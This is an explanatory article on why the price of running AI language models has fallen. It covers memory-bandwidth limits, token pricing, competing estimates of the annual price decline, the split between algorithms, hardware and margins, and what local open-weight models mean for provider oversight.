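# Why AI inference is getting cheaper, and what capable models on local hardware mean for access and control

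## What it costs to run a model

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a translation or a piece of code. The developer pays once for training, the computation that creates the model, but inference costs money every time somebody uses the model. The price of a given level of ability has fallen several-fold a year, much faster than chips alone have improved, and some capable models now run on computers that individuals own.

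### From prompt to answer

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers called parameters. Nearly all of them are weights, the numbers by which the model multiplies its input in one layer after another. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed during inference. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 64 gigabytes (GB).

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for the Claude models, lists an average 10-kilobyte web page as about 2,500 tokens, which works out to about four characters per token.

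Running a model has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and every token requires another pass through all the model's layers.

During both phases the model stores intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values, which its attention mechanism uses to relate that token to later ones. This store is the KV cache. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) likens it to a "private notebook" for each text, which grows by one entry per token and which the model rereads in full at every decode step. Without the notebook, the model would have to process the entire text again for each new token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size at 16 bits:

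bytes of KV cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 in the formula accounts for keys and values, the last 2 is the number of bytes each number takes up, and a "head" is one of the attention mechanism's parallel units. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 140 GB of weights, the cache takes 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. Long documents therefore need a lot of memory on top of the weights.

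### Why memory bandwidth sets the pace

A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them, so its speed depends on how many arithmetic operations it can perform per second and how many bytes per second it can move out of memory (its memory bandwidth). During prefill, the chip fetches each weight once and applies it to every token of the prompt, so arithmetic is usually the slower part. During decode for a single user, it has to fetch each weight again for every token.

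Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts this into a formula for the simplest case, a short text on a single chip:

time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ arithmetic speed)

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The formula takes the larger term, not the sum, because the chip can fetch and calculate at the same time. With one user the fetching term dominates on ordinary data-centre chips, which leaves a rule short enough to do in one's head:

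maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

NVIDIA lists 141 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes (4,800 GB) per second for the H200, a data-centre chip. That is enough memory for the 64 GB of weights in a dense model with 32 billion parameters, all of which the model uses for every token. Reading the weights takes 13.3 milliseconds, so the ceiling is 4,800 ÷ 64, or 75 tokens per second.

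Each token requires 64 billion arithmetic operations. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it could finish them in 0.065 milliseconds. (NVIDIA's headline figure is twice as high, but it applies only when the weights contain a certain pattern of zeros.) While the chip is writing, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. At that rate of arithmetic, it could read a 2,500-token web page in about 0.16 seconds, but writing a page of that length would take 33 seconds.

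The KV cache adds to the bytes read for each new token. In a model with 64 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each per layer, a conversation of 32,000 tokens adds 8.4 GB to each read, which lowers the maximum speed from 75 to 66 tokens per second.

Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips fit the rule. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as its predecessor, the H100, but 43% more bandwidth, and it generates tokens markedly faster when memory is the limit. The rule gives only a ceiling, however, and real systems can fall far short of it. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with one user and plain PyTorch software. In the main test, the L4, a modest card with a bandwidth of 300 GB per second, reached 81% of its ceiling, while the H100, with 3,350 GB per second, reached only 27%.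 Part of the loss came from the main processor, which hands the chip its work in many small jobs. Recording the jobs once and replaying them together made the H100 1.26 times faster but barely sped up the L4. Even then, the H100 reached only about a third of its ceiling. A 64 GB model takes longer to read each time, so fixed delays should matter less, but 75 tokens per second is still the most it could reach.

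A chip's speed also does not matter if the model does not fit in its memory. The L4 has 24 GB of memory and cannot hold the 64 GB model. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a typical workload for Llama 3.1 70B needed from 2 to 576 chips, depending on the make, and that the traffic between so many chips can cancel the advantage of a fast one.

### From answer to bill

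Providers charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. In November 2026 Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, which is also a ratio of one to five. The size of the ratio is a commercial decision, but output is priced higher than input because of how prefill and decode work.

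In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 involves the model reading 50,000 tokens and writing 15,000. The input costs 20 cents, the output 30 cents, and running the session 8 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens repeat text that the model has recently read, the input cost falls to 4.8 cents, because Anthropic can reuse the stored KV cache and skip that part of prefill. Storing the cache takes memory. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a figure of 500 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, and at that rate 40,000 tokens would occupy 20 GB. Anthropic charges a premium for writing to the cache, and the premium is higher for keeping the text an hour than for five minutes.

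Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output even though the user may never see it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) collected runs from models with reasoning switched on and found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens.

### Four quantities that share the word "cost"

Statements that inference has become cheaper can refer to any of four things, which need not move together.

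The price per token is what the provider charges, as in the lists above.

Erdil estimates a provider's own cost per token by dividing the rent of a chip by the number of tokens it produces in that time. He assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. If the chip serves one user at 75 tokens per second, it produces 270,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $7.40 per million. Yet Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models and hosts, found Qwen3 32B, a dense model of this size from the Chinese company Alibaba, on sale for 10 cents per million tokens. Part of the gap arises because that price averages input tokens with more expensive output tokens, and because the host stores the weights at 8 bits instead of 16. Most of the rest comes from batching, in which the host processes many users' requests together so that they share each reading of the weights. Erdil's comparison with 2024 prices for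 two Llama 3 models suggested that hosts charged less than twice the rent of their chips.

The cost per completed task is what the user spends to get something done. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compute the cost of a query as the input price times the input tokens plus the output price times the output tokens. Some attempts fail, and a user who can recognise a failure and try again pays, on average, the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. An invented example shows how this can rise while the price per token falls:

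| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $4 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.020 | $0.040 |
| Success rate | 80% | 90% |
| Cost per completed task | $0.025 | $0.044 |

The price per token has dropped by 60% and the cost per completed task has gone up by 78%. (The example leaves out input tokens for simplicity.)

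A model with a lower list price can cost more to run if it uses more tokens. Chen and colleagues gave one competition mathematics problem to GPT-5.2, at $14 per million output tokens, and to Gemini 3 Flash, at $3. Both solved it, but GPT-5.2 used 1,023 tokens and Gemini used 12,335, nearly all of them for reasoning, so Gemini cost 2.5 times as much. Across eight models and nine sets of tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons. In a revised version of the study, the share rises to about one in three of 336 comparisons (*The Price of Thinking*, 2026). The comparisons measure only spending and run each model at a single reasoning setting, so some of the more expensive runs may have produced better answers.

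Input also matters to the cost of running agents, because they work through many steps and reread their history at each one. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) priced coding tasks at the list rates of the model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the bill.

The price of a fixed capability is what a user pays to reach a given score on a given set of tasks, whichever model they use. In the invented example, this price has not risen, because a user content with 80% can stay with the older model, at 2.5 cents per completed task, as long as somebody offers it. The price of a fixed capability can also fall steeply while the best models stay expensive. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in 2023 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, a drop of only a third. But Astra does far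 more than GPT-4, and anyone who needs only what GPT-4 could do can use much cheaper models.

Researchers can measure the price of a fixed capability per token or per task, and the evidence of a fall is much stronger for the price per token. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to build a quality-adjusted index of the price per completed task, but could not determine whether that price had risen or fallen. All its token counts dated from July or August 2026, so it had to assume that models used the same number of tokens in earlier months. It also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had at some point offered the best value. Because of these gaps in the data, the result is not evidence that tasks have failed to get cheaper, but a fall in token prices alone does not show that they have.

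### Whose machine runs the model

Many of the cheaper models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. People often call such models "local", but they use the word for three different arrangements.

A user can run the model on local hardware, meaning a phone, computer or workstation the user controls. No one else needs to see the prompts, and no one can withdraw the model. The owner pays for the machine and its electricity, and waits longer when the model reasons at length. At 75 tokens per second, Gemini's 12,335 tokens would take nearly three minutes, and GPT-5.2's 1,023 about 14 seconds. The wait could be a real handicap for local use, because Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which covered models from 2025, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times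 as many tokens as closed ones.

A user can instead rent a server and load the same weights onto it. The user still chooses the model, can alter it, and decides whether to filter anything. The cloud company does not normally read the prompts, but it knows who pays for the machine and can end the contract.

The user can also send prompts to a third party that hosts the model and charges by the token. Price and speed may differ between hosts even when the weights are the same. Artificial Analysis found three hosts offering Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode off, at 10, 20 and 44 cents per million tokens. DeepInfra, the cheapest, delivered 28.3 tokens per second, while Amazon delivered 150.5. A project can combine self-hosting with paid access. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen models, which the researchers served themselves,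 and two other models, which they paid to access through OpenRouter, an intermediary.

Where a model runs affects provider oversight, meaning the controls a company can apply because requests pass through its servers. These include identity checks, filters, logs, usage limits, bans and updates. For example, OpenAI lists a model for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences under the heading "Trusted Access", and Anthropic sets usage limits by customer tier. A third-party host of an open-weight model could choose to apply the same kinds of controls, but no company can do so when the model runs on a machine the user owns.

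Only some of the savings in inference carry over to a machine that the user owns. A smaller model that can do the work of a larger one is cheaper to run there too. Batching depends on having many users, so it doesn't help on a personal computer with only one. Data centres can also run prefill and decode on separate machines suited to each phase, but *HyPAIC* (2026) points out that personal AI computers often have to run both on the same hardware.

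## How fast the price of a fixed capability has fallen

Published estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Much of the spread comes from what each researcher measured and over which months.

### Building a price series

The usual recipe starts with a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. For each date, the researcher finds the lowest price at which anyone sells a model that reaches the score, and then fits an exponential curve to those prices:

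price after t years = starting price × e^(−λt)

On this curve the price falls by a factor of e^λ every year and halves every 0.69 ÷ λ years.

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applied the recipe to six benchmarks. One of its series starts from GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. These are the successive cheapest models that scored at least as well, with prices that average input and output tokens and give input more weight:

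| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

Epoch's curve through these six points falls 40-fold a year. Dividing the first price by the last and spreading the fall evenly over the 21 months gives 27-fold a year. If the series had stopped in May 2024, the same calculation would have given about 130-fold, because nearly all of the fall came in the first 14 months. The series tracks only the price of passing 33%, so it does not reflect the improvement in the last row. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, cost about the same as Gemini 1.5 Flash but scored 14 points higher.

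### Following the cheapest model

The best-known estimate, a tenfold fall every year, comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Appenzeller used old prices from the Internet Archive to track the price of reaching a given score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could score 42, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B matched that score for 6 cents, a thousandfold fall. For a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly twelvefold a year. Epoch's curve for GPT-3's level on MMLU also falls about twelvefold a year, so the two analyses agree when they measure nearly the same thing.

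Epoch found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The slowest fall was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The fastest was for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, and it rests on four prices within seven months: $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12. The last price is again Phi 4's, and without it the same fit gives a fall of about 30-fold a year. Epoch cautioned that the fastest drops were also the most recent, which made it less clear that they would persist.

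Both of these analyses measure the price per token, so they miss any change in how many tokens a model needs. Erol and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the "cost-of-pass", the cost of one correct answer, including failed attempts. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), they found that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder competition. The paper's own estimate is a five- to tenfold fall a year.

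Epoch's newer work also measures dollars per question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise a search for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The search covers different models, reasoning settings and token limits. The price fell 13-fold a year on average, or 47% a quarter. This is the best evidence so far that completed tasks have become cheaper too, at least when the tasks are test questions. Roodman and Bye describe a fall over five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch tracked AI costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years.

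The most widely repeated example from this work shows a much faster decline than average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, did about as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, describes this as a roughly 725-fold decline in under 18 months. That is at least 80-fold a year, about six times the average rate that Epoch reports.

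### Following the whole market

The cheapest model that can pass a test may have few users. Two 2026 studies of a wider set of prices found much slower falls.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) compiled 62 launch prices and price changes by hand and sorted them into three tiers by input price. The data run from GPT-3 in 2020 to models of early 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. For flagships, the models above $5 per million input tokens, the fitted curve explained only 3% of the variation, so there was no usable trend. Du attributes this to the high prices companies charged for reasoning models. In late 2024 OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens, and a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at 55 cents.

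Du's tiers group models by price rather than quality, which makes the falls hard to interpret. A model that becomes cheap enough moves to the tier below, so the prices within each tier don't show the whole fall. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently, since the middle tier should run from 50 cents to $5, but Du's example of it begins with GPT-4 at $30, which is a flagship by Du's own definition. The finding about flagships is still useful as a description of list prices for the most expensive models.

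In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute does hold quality constant, but for the whole market at once. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability number per model and then fitted an equation to monthly list prices:

log of price = constant + β × capability + effect of the month

Here β measures how much more sellers charge for a more capable model, and the changes in the month effect show how the price of a fixed capability changed. Economists call this a hedonic index. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year. A conventional index, which follows each model's own price from month to month, fell by only 7% a year, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the quality-adjusted fall came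 entirely from their growing capability.

The decline came in jumps. February and September 2025 account for half of it, and Zhu attributes 43% of the September drop to one small model, GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a modest fall or rise.

With every result converted into the factor by which the price falls each year, the series compare as follows:

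| Series | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Tokens from the cheapest model above an MMLU score | 2021–2024 | about 10× |
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model above a score, six benchmarks | 2021–2025 | 9× to 900× |
| Erol and colleagues | One correct answer | up to 2025 | 3.2× to 24.5× |
| Roodman and Bye | One test question, cheapest route to a score | 2023–2026 | 13× |
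| Du | Input tokens, by price tier | 2020–2026 | 1.9× economy, 1.6× middle, no flagship trend |
| *The Price of Intelligence* | Tokens at constant capability, all models | 2025–2026 | 1.7× |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from timing. A series usually begins when one expensive model first reaches a score. The price then drops steeply for a while as smaller models and rival sellers catch up. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper report on Epoch's 2026 study, gives a fall of 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and just under fivefold a year. It is unclear from the report whether the two years run from the start of the data or from the day a model first reached each score. In the second case, series that mostly cover newly reached scores will show faster falls than series that follow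 old ones.

The window matters even more for the price per completed task. Zhu's three versions of that index are too uncertain to settle the question, and they move in different directions. The one that starts in April 2025 rises by 36% a year and the one that starts in September 2025 more than doubles, while the one that starts in March 2026 falls by 38% a year. Zhu reported a per-task result in an earlier version of the study, from August 2026, but withdrew it in November.

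Reasoning models make prices per token diverge from prices per question. Zhu also used the cheapest-model method and found that the lowest token price fell by 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57% among those above the 75th percentile. Both declines are much slower than Epoch's 13-fold decline, although the periods overlap. Changes in the number of tokens used per question probably explain some of the difference. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of earlier Epoch work, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, matched that score in December with 5 million. Token prices reflect neither this reduction nor the large increase in token use that came with the first reasoning models.

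The measured fall in price also depends on the benchmark. Some abilities have become cheaper faster than others, as the sevenfold gap between Erol and colleagues' two mathematics benchmarks suggests. A company can also train a model on a benchmark's questions, either deliberately or because they have leaked into the training data. A small model trained this way scores above its real ability, so the series records a price cut that buyers don't get when they use the model for other work. Appenzeller acknowledged this weakness in MMLU.

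Zhu tried to estimate how much leakage could matter. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones in the capability scale, and Zhu could test nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models released in different years. Six showed such signs. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years. Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it slowed the estimated fall in price from 40% to 29% a year under Zhu's main method, and from 59% to 32% under a method that treats the capability numbers as exact.

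A company's pricing decision can also change a price series suddenly. In August 2026, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. The cut lowers the price of everything Luna does to a fifth of what it was, without any change to the model. Zhu's main index ends in July, so its flat stretch in 2026 does not reflect the price war that followed.

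### The price of the best model

List prices for the most capable models have barely followed these trends. Appenzeller noted in 2024 that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, its leading model at the time, the same price as GPT-3 at launch. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* named GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 as the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. Astra cost $40 per million output tokens, twice as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The predecessor to Opus 5.5, Opus 5, had launched at half the price of Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Buyers who could accept a model slightly below the best got much better prices in 2026 than those who could not.

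The bill for using the best model also depends on how many tokens it uses, and that number has multiplied. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Ars Technica describes companies curbing their use of AI because of rising bills, in the middle of a price war. A customer who moves to each new model and gives it longer tasks can spend more every year even as any one of the old tasks becomes cheaper.

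### Will high inference costs last?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that these costs seriously limit what AI agents can do in practice. He starts from charts by METR, a research organisation, which show exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete but leave out the cost. By his figures, the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years. He calculated that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of equivalent human work on 45-minute tasks, but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. On the longest tasks o3 could manage, which it failed half the time, the figure was $350 per hour, more than a person would charge. Epoch published a reply to Ord in February 2026.

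Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, extends a model's abilities largely by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs. Companies pay for training once, but the longer outputs add to the cost every time the model does the task. If progress depends on this kind of training, each new ability will be expensive to use when it first appears.

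Epoch AI's reply concedes much of this. When a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, letting it do so is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning. Harder tasks also tend to need more steps, and reinforcement learning does not seem to fit more of them into each pass through the model. But Epoch argues that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since o1 and o3. Its main point is that the cost burden is temporary. gu-log gives Epoch's estimate as a five- to tenfold fall in cost each year, with the drop from 43 million tokens to 5 million as the leading example.

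Ord mostly considers what an ability costs when it first appears, while Epoch considers what the same ability costs later. At Epoch's rate, work that cost $350 an hour would cost $35 to $70 after one year and $3.50 to $14 after two. This assumes that a rate estimated largely from test questions also holds for long software tasks, which need many more steps. If it does, Ord's argument implies that a new ability takes a year or two to become cheap enough for wide use, and that the newest abilities remain expensive.

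Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes even that. It finds that on tasks long enough that current frontier models succeed only half the time, the models cost roughly 3% of what a human would, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. On this account, the cost per task has gone up because the tasks are longer. Since half the attempts fail, a user would need two on average and pay about 6% of the human cost, plus the cost of checking the work. Ord's figures come from 2025 models, and the highest are for models working at the limit of their abilities, where extra spending improves results little.

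## Dividing the fall between algorithms, hardware and profit margins

How long the price of a fixed capability can keep falling depends on why it is falling. A seller can cut its profit margin only until the price gets close to cost, whereas better chips and algorithms lower the cost itself. The cause also matters to people who run models on their own machines, because they pay no host's margin and so gain nothing when hosts reduce it.

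*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT, is the most detailed attempt to separate the three causes. It counts every technical improvement except hardware as algorithmic progress and estimates that this progress alone makes inference about three times cheaper each year.

### Comparing costs at equal scores

The researchers calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark rather than just comparing token prices. They took token prices from archived Artificial Analysis pages covering April 2024 to November 2025, chose the cheapest host each time, and multiplied the prices by the number of tokens each model used when Epoch AI tested it. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to resolve real issues in software projects.

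For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

log of cost = constant + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time in years

Here logit(score) is the natural logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). It stretches the scale near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 99% counts slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%. β₂ measures how cost changes over time among models with equal scores, with cost falling by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. On GPQA, β₂ is about −1.67, so cost falls 5.3-fold a year.

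The main estimate covers only models on the price-performance frontier, which excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The researchers fitted the equation once to frontier models of every licence and once to open-weight models only. Because anyone can host an open-weight model, the researchers expect competition to keep margins on these models low. On that assumption, the fall in price among open-weight models comes from technology, and any extra fall among all models comes from shrinking margins.

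### Working through the numbers

On GPQA, costs fell 5.32-fold a year across all frontier models and 4.60-fold among open-weight ones. The researchers put hardware progress at 1.43-fold a year and divided it out:

algorithms = 4.60 ÷ 1.43 = 3.22

margins = 5.32 ÷ 4.60 = 1.16

The three factors multiply to give the total, so their logarithms add. The logarithms are 1.17 for algorithms, 0.36 for hardware and 0.14 for margins, which sum to 1.67. By this measure, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall, hardware for 21% and margins for 9%.

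On the mock AIME, costs fell 11.66-fold among all frontier models and 4.68-fold among open-weight ones. The same steps give factors of 3.28 for algorithms and 2.49 for margins, or shares of about 48% for algorithms, 15% for hardware and 37% for margins. The algorithmic factor is almost the same on both tests, and nearly all of the difference between their results is in the part the method assigns to margins.

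All of these numbers are very uncertain. The 90% interval for the algorithmic factor runs from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME, even though the calculation treats the hardware figure as exact. On SWE-bench the total fall is 4.7-fold, with an interval from 0.7 to 32, and there were too few open-weight models to split it. The paper gives no interval for margins, but if the two fits were independent, it would be about 0.4 to 3.4 on GPQA and 0.8 to 8 on AIME. The fits share some models, so the true intervals are probably narrower, but the data do not firmly show that margins shrank.

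The equation treats every price change as an independent observation, but the 138 GPQA observations come from only 93 models, so the published intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers also left out price increases, which they attribute mostly to cheap hosts dropping old models. That is a sensible reason, but leaving out the increases tilts the sample towards falling prices.

### Do open-weight prices follow costs?

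Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explained their use of open-weight prices in an earlier blog post. They had noticed that prices for the same model varied a good deal and that its developer often charged more than outside hosts, so they use the lowest price. When a reader questioned whether the lowest price equals cost, they agreed that many hosts still set up their service for fast replies, which raises the cost per token. They hope that the cheapest hosts at least make similar choices.

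The estimate is wrong only if hosts' markup over their costs changed. If hosts always charged twice their costs, the doubling would cancel out of the yearly change. Suppose instead that open-weight hosts charged twice their costs in April 2024 and exactly their costs 19 months later. The shrinking markup would then account for a 1.55-fold fall in prices each year, and the algorithmic factor on GPQA would drop from 3.2 to 2.1. Erdil's comparison of 2024 prices with chip rents suggests that the initial markup was below two, so the error could be larger only if hosts ended up selling at a loss.

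The markup quite likely changed, because the data start just as competition was increasing. Du tested 60 launch prices and price changes for a break in the trend and found the strongest break in May 2024. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market with a model at 14 cents. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the price war also reached the open-weight market, which is supposed to be the neutral comparison.

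The margin factor also has problems. *The Price of Progress* describes it as the fall among closed models divided by the fall among open-weight ones, but its tables give the fall for all models together. Since that group includes the open-weight models, the ratio probably understates any change in closed companies' margins. But a closed company that found a better algorithm and kept it secret would raise the ratio without changing its margin. The researchers argue that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year, so the rate of technical progress should be similar in both groups. They also point to a sudden drop in cost among models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA. Open-weight models show no such drop, which fits a price war better than a technical advance.

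### Does the frontier represent other models?

The split changes completely when the sample includes models that are off the frontier. The table applies the same arithmetic to both samples, with hardware at 1.43 throughout:

| Benchmark and sample | Fall, all licences | Fall, open-weight | Algorithms | Margins | Share of algorithms / hardware / margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, frontier | 5.3× | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.2× | 70 / 21 / 9% |
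| GPQA, all models | 3.8× | 1.2× | 0.85× | 3.1× | −12 / 27 / 85% |
| AIME, frontier | 11.7× | 4.7× | 3.3× | 2.5× | 48 / 15 / 37% |
| AIME, all models | 7.0× | 2.7× | 1.9× | 2.6× | 32 / 18 / 50% |

Across all open-weight models on GPQA, the algorithmic factor is 0.85 (interval 0.43 to 1.70), which means no progress. The researchers argue that developers build models for many purposes, such as speed or skills that GPQA does not test, so a model that looks expensive on GPQA may be efficient at something else. That is plausible, and a buyer who cares about cost would choose from the frontier anyway.

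But the rule for entering the frontier sample also biases the estimate towards a fast fall. A later model is included only if no earlier model beats it on both price and score, so models that offer poor value are excluded from the later months. A model also qualifies more easily if its developer tuned it to this particular test. The threefold figure is therefore best read as how fast the best available offer improved on these tests, rather than how fast a typical open-weight model improved.

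Even on the frontier, the rate of decline varied widely around the average. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Dividing 1.7 by 1.43 to remove the effect of hardware leaves 1.2-fold a year for algorithms and margins together.

### The hardware figure

The factor of 1.43 seems to come from a mistake. Epoch AI found that the computing performance a dollar buys rises by about 30% a year. The researchers treated this as a 30% fall in the cost of a given performance, which gives a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. But if a dollar buys 1.3 times as much, the cost falls by only 23%, and the right divisor is 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic factor on GPQA from 3.2 to 3.5 and its share from 70% to 76%.

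That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about whether 30% is the right rate for inference. The rate measures arithmetic per dollar, but memory bandwidth often limits inference speed. If the hosts' hardware costs had halved every year, the algorithmic factor would be only 2.3.

Multiplying the three factors is sound in principle, because price equals the amount of computing times the cost per unit times the markup. But the factors can depend on each other. For example, a model stored in 4-bit numbers saves the most on a chip that can calculate in 4 bits, and using a single average rate for hardware improvement attributes much of that joint gain to algorithms.

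In the blog post, Gundlach and colleagues compared the current prices of older and newer open-weight models, which all now run on current chips, so they did not need the hardware figure. A regression gave a three- to fourfold fall a year, while following the cheapest model in each band of scores gave about twelvefold. The comparison also excludes improvements in serving software that help old and new models alike, and it ignores differences in how many tokens the models use.

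Du's split is more extreme, attributing 103.7% of the price fall to a productivity residual and −0.9% to graphics chips. The paper doesn't show how it calculated these figures. Because its data are prices, a residual like this also includes any cut in profit margins, and Du attributes the faster fall after May 2024 to competition. The split is not good evidence that hardware contributed nothing.

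### Other estimates of the same rate

*The Price of Progress* supports the threefold estimate by citing *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), which it describes as a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 after controlling for hardware. But the 3.1-fold gain is in accuracy. The best model for local hardware answered 23.2% of the study's test queries successfully in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. That gain is less than 1.8-fold a year when spread evenly over the two years, and it does not measure a fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score.

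The energy study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues is more useful as a warning about such splits, because the result depends on the metric even when the models and chips are the same. Measured by accuracy per watt of power, hardware improved 1.7-fold, so better models account for about two-thirds of the total gain. Measured by accuracy per joule of energy, hardware improved 5.9-fold, because newer chips also finish sooner, and the models' share drops to about 40%.

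Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, asks whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself on a fixed stock of chips. In his model, that depends heavily on how fast the computing needed for a fixed task falls. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. He gives the estimates these weights:

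| What the estimate measures | Period | Fall per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a GPQA score with open-weight models, less hardware | 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Computing to train a language model to a given performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| The part of language-model training gains that does not depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1× | 1/6 |
| Computing to train an image classifier to a given accuracy | About a decade from 2012 | 2.5× | 1/6 |

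The weighted average, taken on a logarithmic scale, is 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 7.5. The third estimate comes from experiments that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. It is so low because most of the gain appeared only at large scale, and Tadepalli excludes that part.

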